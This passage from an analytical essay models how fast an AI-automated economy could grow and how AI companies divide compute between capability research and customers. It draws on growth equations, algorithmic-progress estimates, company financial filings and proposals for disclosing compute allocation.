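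A machine's short life matters less when the economy grows quickly. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger by the end of a 30-year machine's life, so the machine's later output would hardly matter. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that builders should then choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, accepting a higher δ in return for a higher β.

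### Delays in making chips and supplying power

Delays in bringing equipment into use also slow growth. Suppose each new piece of equipment comes into use τ years after the factory makes it. The equipment arriving today is then the output of a smaller economy τ years ago, and if the owners reinvest everything, the growth rate r satisfies

r = β × e^(−rτ)

With a one-year delay, a β of 0.11 gives growth of 10 per cent, one percentage point less than without the delay. A β of 1 gives 57 per cent, and doubling it to 2 raises growth only to 85 per cent. In the series' around-the-clock case with robots and compute, delaying buildings by two years lowers the maximum rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

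Some people who follow AI closely expect advanced chips to be the main obstacle. Only a few firms can make them, and these firms depend on highly specialised suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the most advanced circuits. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. But its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML is looking for ways to expand further.

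Capacity that grows by 30 per cent a year doubles in 2.6 years, while an economy growing at a rate of 0.59 a year doubles in 14 months. If the number of lithography machines stayed on ASML's path and each machine printed no more than before, the supply of advanced chips could not keep pace with that economy for long. But ASML is expanding with human workers, and it has to guess how long demand will last. Its plans are evidence about the next two years, but only weak evidence about what automated factories could do.

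Power has similar problems. An article in Manufacturing Dive reports that connecting a new site to the US grid takes three to seven years and that transformers have lead times of several years. It forecasts that 30 to 50 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 will slip to 2028.

Binder answers that most of these waits are due to backlogs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a large power transformer takes about three months to build, with the rest of the delay spent waiting for a place in the factory. Advanced chips take about 90 days to go through a chip factory. In balanced growth, there are enough factories to make everything on time, so the calculation includes building times but not backlogs.

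This is right for an economy that already has the right proportions, but when the proportions are wrong, we should expect a queue. Shortening it requires more transformer factories, and building them takes machines and construction crews that other industries also want. The backlogs therefore affect the first few years more than the eventual growth rate. The third part of the series also assumes, for its fastest cases, that AI eliminates regulatory delays entirely. Automation could prepare a permit application in minutes, but a government would still have to decide to grant it sooner.

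The other reply is that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could expand the chip industry greatly and accept its long lead times. Robots may also be able to use less advanced chips, which are easier to produce in bulk. The first point is less convincing because money is not the only shortage. An input–output table records what an average factory in an industry buys, and the US table covers ordinary chips for cars as well as chips for AI. Much of the most advanced chipmaking happens in Taiwan, with machines from the Netherlands, so US data are weak evidence about how quickly the supply chain for advanced chips can reproduce itself.

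### Resources and jobs that resist automation

Raw materials could also hold growth back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in about five years.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* largely agrees about oil. Building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil. An electrified economy could continue without it, but more slowly. With costs projected for 2030, the around-the-clock rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the electricity, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably optimistic, because four hours of storage may be too little for a reliable supply.

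Metals seem less restrictive at first. Iron and aluminium are abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. As the economy grew, mines would have to dig poorer copper ore. In an economy twice today's size, each tonne of copper would need about 1.4 times as much mining capital as it does now. In an economy ten times today's size, it would need more than three times as much, though this estimate is unreliable because the remaining copper is much harder to separate from rock. The estimates stop there, so they don't show whether an economy 30 times as large is possible, but scarce metals seem unlikely to prevent the first two or three doublings.

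Work that machines cannot do is a harder problem. Jones and Tonetti study "weak links", tasks that hold back production however good the others become. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown 87 per cent less between 1950 and 2023, even with machines improving as they did at the tasks already automated. Better machines helped mainly because businesses kept automating more tasks.

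Binder replies that a few remaining tasks would only postpone the problem. If people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that takes about five years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. The arithmetic works if the freed workers can do the remaining task. Displaced shop assistants could probably learn to guide a robot through an awkward repair, but few could quickly become specialists in lithography optics. A shortage of these specialists could slow growth long before production had risen twentyfold.

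These objections make the annual doubling less certain and imply slower growth in the early years, but they don't rule out an automated economy growing much faster than today's. Vasco Grilo, sharing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, since the calculation starts after AI has learned to do all the necessary work.

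### Research compute does not build chips

How an AI company divides its compute between research and customers is a different decision from the one that sets growth in these models. Raising the research share, x, from 40 to 60 per cent does not directly increase the number of chips the world's factories can make next year. That number depends on decisions by chipmakers, power companies and their suppliers.

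AI companies influence those decisions mainly by placing orders. An order for chips gives ASML's customers a reason to buy more lithography machines, whether the chips will run experiments or answer users' questions. If a company pays for its chips with revenue from sales, serving customers may do more for the chip industry in the short run than research.

Compute can also help build factories by doing the work of engineers or controlling robots. In Binder's automated economy, data-centre operators sell this service to every other industry. When the customer makes capital goods, the compute it buys belongs to the capital-goods sector, as chip design does, even though the AI company records it as external inference.

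Research could still matter a great deal, because somebody must first develop AI that can run the factories. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can reproduce themselves, would dramatically raise growth. Automating research and development would speed up the shift to faster growth but might not cause it by itself.

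## Research compute produces knowledge, not machines

A research result can be used in many places at once, whereas each factory that needs a lathe has to buy its own. If engineers find a way to get 10 per cent more work from each chip, their company can use the method on every chip it has. The method is worth 100 extra chips to a company with 1,000 chips and 100,000 to a company with a million, although the research cost the same. Economists call such knowledge non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

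A trained model is non-rival too. A company pays for training once and can then copy the model onto as many chips as it likes. *GATE* therefore treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use.

It also treats better software differently from better hardware. Software makes both old and new chips more productive, while a better chip design helps only when a company installs new chips. Suppose a company keeps a constant number of chips and replaces a third of them every year. A design that doubles a chip's speed raises the company's capacity by a third in the first year and takes three years to double it. An algorithm that doubles each chip's useful work doubles capacity at once. Feldman's model cannot represent this because it keeps the output–capital ratio constant.

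### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI points out that a company may train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. It derives from this "train-once-deploy-many" property how output depends on compute. Let T be the compute a company spends on training a model and I the compute it spends on running it. The derivation needs two assumptions:

- With a given model, twice as much inference produces twice as much output.
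- A developer can divide training compute by any factor and keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by that factor to the power c.

Output must then be proportional to

I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is about 1, but the estimate is very uncertain. A company that doubles its compute can double both I and T, which multiplies its output by 2^(1+c), or by four if c is 1. In Feldman's economy, doubling the machines in both sectors only doubles output.

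*GATE* writes the same trade-off as training compute × (extra inference)^(1/m), where m equals c and lies between about 1 and 2. In its example, a company has trained a model with 10^30 operations and lets it use 100 times the normal inference on hard tasks. If m is 2, the model can then match one trained with 10^31 operations that uses normal inference.

The trade-off between training and inference compute works only over a few orders of magnitude. *GATE* assumes that if a task is too complex for a model, no amount of extra inference will help and the company has to train a larger one. Epoch AI argues that increasing returns don't need an unlimited trade-off, because a company that expands training and inference together can keep the ratio between them within the range where it works. But the increasing returns must end eventually, because a model needs at least about one arithmetic operation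 to produce a token (a word or part of a word), however much it is trained.

### A higher share, but the same growth rate

To compare research with machine-building, we need an equation for how knowledge grows. Let A be the amount of service a company gets from each unit of compute, K its total compute and x its research share. A standard assumption is that A improves at the rate

A' = (xK)^ε × A^φ

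The exponent ε measures how much additional research compute helps. If ε is 0.5, as in Gan's model, doubling research compute speeds up research by 41 per cent. The other exponent, φ, is positive if past discoveries make further progress easier, and negative if they make it harder because researchers have already found the easy improvements. *GATE* takes equations of this form from a 1995 growth theory by the economist Charles Jones and uses them for software and hardware, with research spending in place of compute.

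Suppose that compute grows at a constant rate G and that φ is below 1. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of A:

g = (xK)^ε / A^(1−φ)

If g is to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at εG and the bottom at (1 − φ)g, so

g = εG/(1 − φ)

The long-run growth rate does not depend on the research share, x. If a company doubles x, it makes faster progress for a while, but each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last, so growth returns to its old rate. In Feldman's model, doubling the reinvestment share permanently doubles the growth rate. Research would behave more like Feldman's machines if φ were 1, because a constant amount of research compute would then keep A growing at a constant rate, and a larger share would raise that rate.

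Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, find a similar link between progress and growth in compute. They measure progress by the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and they derive that the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to that of compute. If growth in compute halved, growth in the time horizon would halve too. Their model assumes that software alone cannot produce runaway progress, so it is not evidence against that possibility.

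The research share still affects the level of A. Write θ for ε/(1 − φ). In the long run, A is proportional to (xK)^θ, and the services that customers receive, (1 − x)KA, are proportional to

(1 − x) × x^θ × K^(1+θ)

This has the same form as Epoch AI's formula, with θ in place of c. Raising x by 1 per cent improves A by θ per cent but reduces the compute that serves customers by x/(1 − x) per cent. The two effects balance, and services are highest, at

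x = θ/(1 + θ)

If ε and φ are both 0.5, θ is 1 and the company should use half its compute for research. The table shows how this share changes with φ when ε is 0.5 and compute doubles every year.

| φ | θ | Yearly improvement in A | Research share that gives the most services |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 1.2 times | 20 per cent |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 33 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times | 50 per cent |
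| 0.75 | 2 | 4 times | 67 per cent |

A share slightly above or below the best one reduces services only a little. When θ is 1, customers get 96 per cent of the highest possible services at a share of 40 or 60 per cent, but only 36 per cent at a share of 10 per cent.

A company that moves to the best research share still has to wait for the gain. Suppose ε and φ are 0.5, compute doubles every year, and the company raises its research share from 20 to 50 per cent. Because it can switch chips between uses, its services immediately fall 37.5 per cent below their old path. They catch up after 21 months and eventually settle 56 per cent above that path, but then grow no faster than before. Under Mahalanobis's higher share, catching up took 24 years, after which the lead kept widening.

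The formula for x ignores this wait, since it compares companies that have always used the same share. A planner who counts the wait, using the impatience ρ and the aversion to inequality over time η from Weitzman's problem, should choose a long-run share that satisfies

x/(1 − x) = εg/(ρ + η(G + g) − G − φg)

With the same values and a ρ of 0.03, the best share is 48 per cent if η is 1, 16 per cent if η is 2 and 10 per cent if η is 3. The best share falls steeply because services on this path quadruple every year, so later users will have far more anyway.

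A temporary cut in research does less lasting damage than a permanent one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if companies slow AI down by moving compute out of capability research, they could later move it back and cause a spike in progress. The equation for A produces a small spike of this kind. If a company halves its research share for one year, A ends the year 16 per cent below its old path. When the company restores the share, A at first grows about 9 per cent faster than its normal rate, and two years later the gap has narrowed to 8 per cent. Larsen and colleagues are more worried about a limit that lets researchers keep finding better algorithms without using them, because a company that broke the limit could apply all of them at once.

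### When AI does the research

So far, a better model has improved only the service to customers. If AI also does the research, a better model makes research compute more productive too. The research input becomes xKA instead of xK, and the equation becomes

A' = (xKA)^ε × A^φ = (xK)^ε × A^(ε+φ)

If compute stays constant, what happens next depends on the sum of the two exponents:

- If ε + φ is below 1, progress slows down. Steady growth still requires more compute, and in the long run the research share again affects only the level of A.
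- If ε + φ is exactly 1, A grows at the constant rate (xK)^ε. The research share now sets the growth rate, as λ does in Feldman's model, but doubling the share raises growth by a factor of 2^ε rather than two.
- If ε + φ is above 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster. In the equation, A becomes infinite after 1/((ε + φ − 1) × g₀) years, where g₀ is its growth rate at the start.

With an ε of 0.5, a φ of 0.75 and a starting growth rate g₀ of 1 a year, the wait is four years. If the company halves its research share, g₀ falls by a factor of 2^ε, or 1.41, and the wait rises by the same factor to 5.7 years. The share affects only when the acceleration comes, and it matters less if the company's compute is growing anyway. If compute doubles every year, the wait is 2.5 years, and halving the share extends it to 3.1.

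Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by that date. *GATE* caps the efficiency of both software and hardware. The limits could still be far enough away for the acceleration to matter a great deal.

Epoch AI also works out what happens if AI can manufacture chips, which combines the research and hardware readings of the model. In its example, half of all chips train better AI and the other half run the AI that makes more chips. If c and both starting stocks equal 1, the number of chips doubles after 1.05 units of time, again after another 0.65, and a third time after another 0.43. It becomes infinite at time 3.14. Machines that only copy themselves, like Feldman's, take the same time for each doubling.

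Software research might not accelerate by itself but might with help from other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth is explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

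An example with invented numbers shows why links between fields matter. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in software slows further software progress by 0.1 per cent, even with AI doing the research, and each 1 per cent improvement in hardware slows further hardware progress by 0.4 per cent. Neither field can accelerate alone. But suppose a 1 per cent improvement in hardware also speeds up software progress by 0.5 per cent. Even a weak link back from software to hardware will then let the two fields accelerate together. A 1 per cent improvement in software only has to speed up hardware progress by more than 0.08 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.08 equals 0.1 × 0.4.

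Davidson and colleagues get a similar result from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottleneck tasks do not change this as long as automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The six-year figure assumes that AI takes over all software research, so it is a poor guide to dates, but the result is still a good reason to care about small amounts of automation in other sectors.

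### How fast algorithms are improving

Everyone who measures algorithmic progress finds that it is fast, but the estimates vary widely. One method tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that this cost had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 24-fold on MATH 500, another mathematics test. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so they are an imperfect measure of A.

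Another approach is to track how much training compute it takes to match an existing level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the standard estimate, a 3-fold fall each year between 2012 and 2023, with a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The newer figures include gains from later stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates a fall of about 6-fold a year.

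These rates imply very different research shares. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If a company's research compute grows that fast and all its algorithmic progress comes from that compute, θ is the logarithm of yearly progress divided by the logarithm of 4.

| Yearly fall in the training compute needed | θ | Research share that gives the most services |
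|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.8 | 44 per cent |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 56 per cent |
| 16-fold | 2.0 | 67 per cent |
| 60-fold | 3.0 | 75 per cent |

These shares are probably too high. Companies have also hired more researchers and learned from one another's work, and the calculation attributes the effects of both to their own compute. The 60-fold figure is especially doubtful as a measure of research at the frontier, because catching up is easier than leading. For example, a developer that is behind can train a small model on the outputs of a better one (distillation).

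Algorithmic progress may also be less separate from compute than the equation assumes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a huge improvement whose advantage over the older design grows with scale. A company with few chips therefore gains less from this discovery than a company with many. *GATE* acknowledges that its single measure of software efficiency misses such differences.

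More recent evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This might be the first sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

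A more mundane explanation also fits. The forum commenter gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed a problem, applied a backlog of ordinary human discoveries and used compute it had previously been unable to use well. The loss would drop quickly towards the level it should already have reached, then resume falling at the old rate. A few more models should show which explanation is right.

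Loss also fails to capture a large part of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when developers began using more reinforcement learning and inference. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

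In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if researchers need compute to find better algorithms, as the equation for A assumes. A company could then make most of its progress through algorithms and still fall behind if it cut its research compute.

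Whether AI is already doing enough research to change the growth law is harder to establish. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which assessed Anthropic from the inside in October, found the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this could be a late version of what happened at OpenAI, where progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025. AI coding assistants were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's jump, even if they caused Anthropic's.

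That is a strong argument for caution, though the two jumps may have had different causes. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimated in early 2026 that AI made engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the work and researchers also have to wait for compute to run their experiments. The equation with xKA assumes that a better model makes the whole research process more productive, which was clearly not true at that point. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures are probably already too low.

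Faster progress would not prove that ε + φ is above 1, because the original equation also predicts faster progress when growth in compute speeds up, even if humans do all the research. A convincing test would need figures for progress, research compute and the amount of research AI performs, all over the same period. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the last two.

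### Copying and obsolescence

A country that built a steelworks could be fairly sure of keeping it, but an AI company may not keep its discoveries to itself. Suppose N companies have equal amounts of compute and each can immediately use what any of them discovers. A company that uses more compute for research then bears the full cost in lost services but contributes only part of the research it benefits from. If each one chooses its share to maximise its own services, taking the others' shares as given, they all choose

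x = θ/(N + θ)

When θ is 1, a single company chooses 50 per cent, two companies choose 33 per cent each and four choose 20 per cent each. With four, customers get 64 per cent of the services they would get if all four companies used the best share. *GATE* has an optional feature that models this problem, in which the planner ignores some of the wider benefits of research and so invests too little.

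Competition had the opposite effect in the earlier example of two companies, where each had to keep reinvesting to avoid falling behind, because each kept whatever it built. Real AI companies are between these two cases, since copying takes time and a lead is valuable while it lasts. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best freely available models running on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If A doubles every year, a one-year lead means twice as much service from each chip.

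Companies therefore try to slow copying. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy raises a company's reward for research, but it also leads several companies to use compute to find the same thing.

Once an algorithm gets out, a rival may not need much compute to use it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. By *GATE*'s figures, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year and costs about $30,000. At full speed, about 3,300 of these chips, costing about $100 million, could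 perform 10^26 operations in a year. Real training runs are less efficient, so a rival would need more chips, but many companies could afford them.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) thinks this is bad news for international agreements that would publish algorithms and rely on monitoring the few data centres large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Even so, a rival can use an algorithm without repeating the failed experiments behind it, which can take far more compute than the final training run.

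Fast progress also makes models obsolete quickly. If a company stopped research while its rivals were a year behind, they would catch up within a year, and after two years they would offer twice as much service from each chip as the company. Companies also have less time to earn back the cost of training. A model that costs $1 billion to train has to earn about $83 million a month above its running costs if it stays competitive for a year, and $250 million a month if customers leave it after four months.

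A company can still use the methods behind an obsolete model to build the next one, so it loses less than a factory owner who scraps a machine. *GATE* goes further and adds each year's training compute to a running total, as if earlier training never lost its value. This makes little difference while training compute grows quickly. If each run uses four times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier runs together use only a third as much as the latest. But if a company trained five models of equal size from scratch, *GATE* would count them as one training run five times as large, even though the compute spent on one model would not make the others more capable.

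## What share of compute AI companies put into capability

The best share of a company's compute to put into research came out between 44 and 75 per cent for the rates of algorithmic progress that researchers have measured. Outsiders have to piece together the shares companies actually choose from financial accounts, press reports and disclosures about electrical power.

The firmest figures come from the accounts that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its planned share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense, for the first half of the year, compared with revenue of $16.286 billion. Gan calculates from the accounts that at most 27 per cent of compute spending over the same period, or about $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers. At least $6.5 billion went to everything else.

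That remainder also covers safety research, ordinary internal use and serving free users, who are also consumers in Feldman's sense. If these three took 15 per cent of spending, the share for capability research could be as low as 58 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, after a higher research share in 2024. Gan cites earlier Epoch AI work for the 2024 figure and for Anthropic's research share in 2025. All the shares in the table are measured in dollars spent and include some safety work.

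| Company and period | Share (per cent) | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75 | Research and development, including training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50 | Research and development, including training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60 | Research and development, including training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62 | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73 | Everything except paying customers |

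For Google DeepMind and Meta, even the total is uncertain. Both labs get their compute from parent companies that also use chips for advertising and rent them to other firms. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says it is also unclear how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's existing business. A research share calculated from such a total would be little better than a guess. None of the five developers in this data set is Chinese.

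### How one company can have several research shares

Published estimates of the share that goes to "training" can differ widely even when they describe the same company in the same year. Often they count different things. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how a company might report its compute:

- 64 per cent goes to capability research.
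- 4 per cent goes to other research.
- 21 per cent serves customers, including 2 per cent for conversations that the company later uses in training.
- 4 per cent runs classifiers that check for misuse.
- 7 per cent is idle.

The next table shows the range of possible answers for this one company. The first row assumes that final training runs take a third of the compute for capability research. That figure is only illustrative, but Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs.

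| What the share counts | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 21 |
| Capability research | 64 |
| Capability research and the reused conversations | 66 |
| The same, as a share of compute that is not idle | 71 |
| Everything except serving customers | 79 |

The share of compute put into capability could correctly be given as 21 per cent, counting only training, or 79 per cent, counting everything except the cost of serving customers. Gan's figures for Anthropic use the second definition, so they belong at the high end of any comparison.

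Cloud companies also sell access to the developers' models, and the developers have accounted for these sales differently. Anthropic pays for the compute behind them and records all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 per cent of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted, and it did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so its figures for the two are not quite comparable.

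Counting the compute that cloud companies use to run a developer's models could make its research share much lower. Microsoft's compute for OpenAI's models may have been as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, and adding that much would cut OpenAI's 2025 research share from 50 to 40 per cent. For Anthropic, inference sold through cloud companies was roughly 10 per cent of its compute, and leaving it out would raise the research share from 60 to 67 per cent. Leaving this compute out seems better for a comparison with Feldman, since a developer may not be able to choose to use it for research.

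Dollars are also a poor measure of computation. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, yet by Epoch AI's median estimates it ended the year with 68 per cent as much computing capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them, since it uses many Amazon and Google chips. Chip costs can also differ within a company. If research chips cost half as much per operation as the chips that serve customers, a company that spends 50 per cent of its compute budget on research devotes 67 per cent of its operations to it.

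### Why these figures do not measure λ

The figures describe how companies use all their compute, whereas Feldman's λ describes only where new machines go. Annual spending gives a rough idea of how much the two can differ. OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If research accounted for three quarters of spending in 2024 and half in 2025, research spending rose from $5.1 billion to about $8.2 billion. Research therefore received only about a third of the additional $9.5 billion. If OpenAI kept dividing additional spending this way, research's share of the total would keep falling towards a third.

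Anthropic seems to have done the opposite. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, an average of $3.4 billion per half-year, compared with $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Applying Gan's shares of 62 and 73 per cent to these half-year figures implies that about 80 per cent of the additional spending went to uses other than paying customers.

These estimates are weak. If OpenAI's 2025 research share was 45 per cent, research received about 24 per cent of the increase, and if it was 55 per cent, research received about 41 per cent. The Anthropic calculation mixes press reports with audited accounts and treats Gan's lower limits as exact. Changes in rental prices also affect both results. But the gap between a third and four fifths is wide enough to suggest that the two companies moved in different directions.

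A company that can switch its chips between uses might give a new data centre to customers and move the same number of older chips to research. In that case, only the net change in chips for each use is meaningful. For research, that change could be negative even in a year when the company bought many chips.

Internal inference is also hard to classify, because an employee may use the same model for capability research, such as writing training code, and for other work, such as writing billing software. Anthropic has published figures on how it divided its research compute between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research took 70 per cent of all Anthropic's compute, this would be about 8 per cent of the total. One week is too short to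 show a trend, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down AI development.

Some compute both serves customers and helps improve models, since conversations with customers can become training data. Dean and Larsen count such conversations as capability compute, which makes sense for predicting how fast models will improve, but a measure of how much consumers receive should count them as consumer goods. If users' data make research more productive, the research share will understate how much of the company's compute contributes to better models.

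Finally, a company decides how many chips to buy separately from how it uses the ones it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 45 times its annual rate of spending in the first half of 2026. Forlini's figure was up to $567 billion, presumably because it covers fewer contracts. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These sums affect how much compute the companies will have, but we can't tell from them what share will go to research.

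Under the hardware reading, where λ concerns chip factories and power plants, company figures are even less relevant. The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Its estimates for the five developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million.

### What a company would have to publish

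The best starting point is the proposal by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, that companies track how many operations they use for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. The proposal is meant to detect AI taking over research, which should make internal inference grow faster than external. Counting operations would remove the distortion from chip prices, and separate categories would let readers apply their own definition of research.

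To measure λ, a company would have to add a few things to this list.

| Additional figure | Why the comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Compute added and retired in each period | λ is a share of new capacity, so replacements must be separate from growth |
| Net change in the compute given to each use | Chips can move after the company installs them |
| Internal inference, divided by purpose | Only part of it is capability research |
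| External inference that the company later uses in training | It counts as both consumption and investment |
| Orders for future chips | Growth in compute depends on them and not on the research share |

With the first two, anyone could calculate a net λ. Let K₀ and K₁ be a company's total compute at the start and end of a period, and x₀ and x₁ its research shares. Then

λ = (x₁K₁ − x₀K₀)/(K₁ − K₀)

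If a company grows from 100 to 200 units of compute while its research share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, its research compute grows from 50 to 80 units. Research therefore gets 30 of the 100 added units, so λ is 30 per cent.

The formula is very sensitive to errors when applied over short periods. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies might publish their allocation every two weeks. If a company's compute doubles every year, it grows by only 2.7 per cent in two weeks, so an error of one percentage point in x₁ would change λ by 38 points. Over a full year, the same error would change λ by two points. Frequent reports would help people notice a sudden shift of compute into research, but λ should be calculated from annual figures.

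Chan and colleagues think collecting the data would be fairly easy, since companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan large training runs. Sorting it into categories is harder, and companies with different ways of working may sort the same activity differently. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job with its chip type, running time and the person or customer responsible. Software and staff would then classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capability.

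How much to trust companies' answers depends on what they stand to lose. Dean and Larsen aim to limit capability research, and in their example of a slowdown its share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. A company under such a limit would have a strong reason to label capability experiments as safety research. Dean and Larsen think that basic auditing would not be enough in that case, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. A company that published its allocation only to inform the public would have less reason to mislabel its work, though it might still want to look more careful than it was.

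Secrecy is probably the larger obstacle. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. Many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. One solution they suggest is confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect the companies but would have hidden the apparent divergence between OpenAI and Anthropic.

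An auditor could instead publish percentages without the evidence behind them. METR accepted similar terms when it assessed Anthropic, but kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but competitors would learn much less from a percentage than from a list of experiments.

Even complete figures of this kind would leave out βk, which the growth rate depends on as much as λ. Chan and colleagues' closest metric to βk is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. It combines the effects of better algorithms, better data and larger training runs, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the compute a company gave to research.

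## The Soviet record and the assumption of unlimited labour

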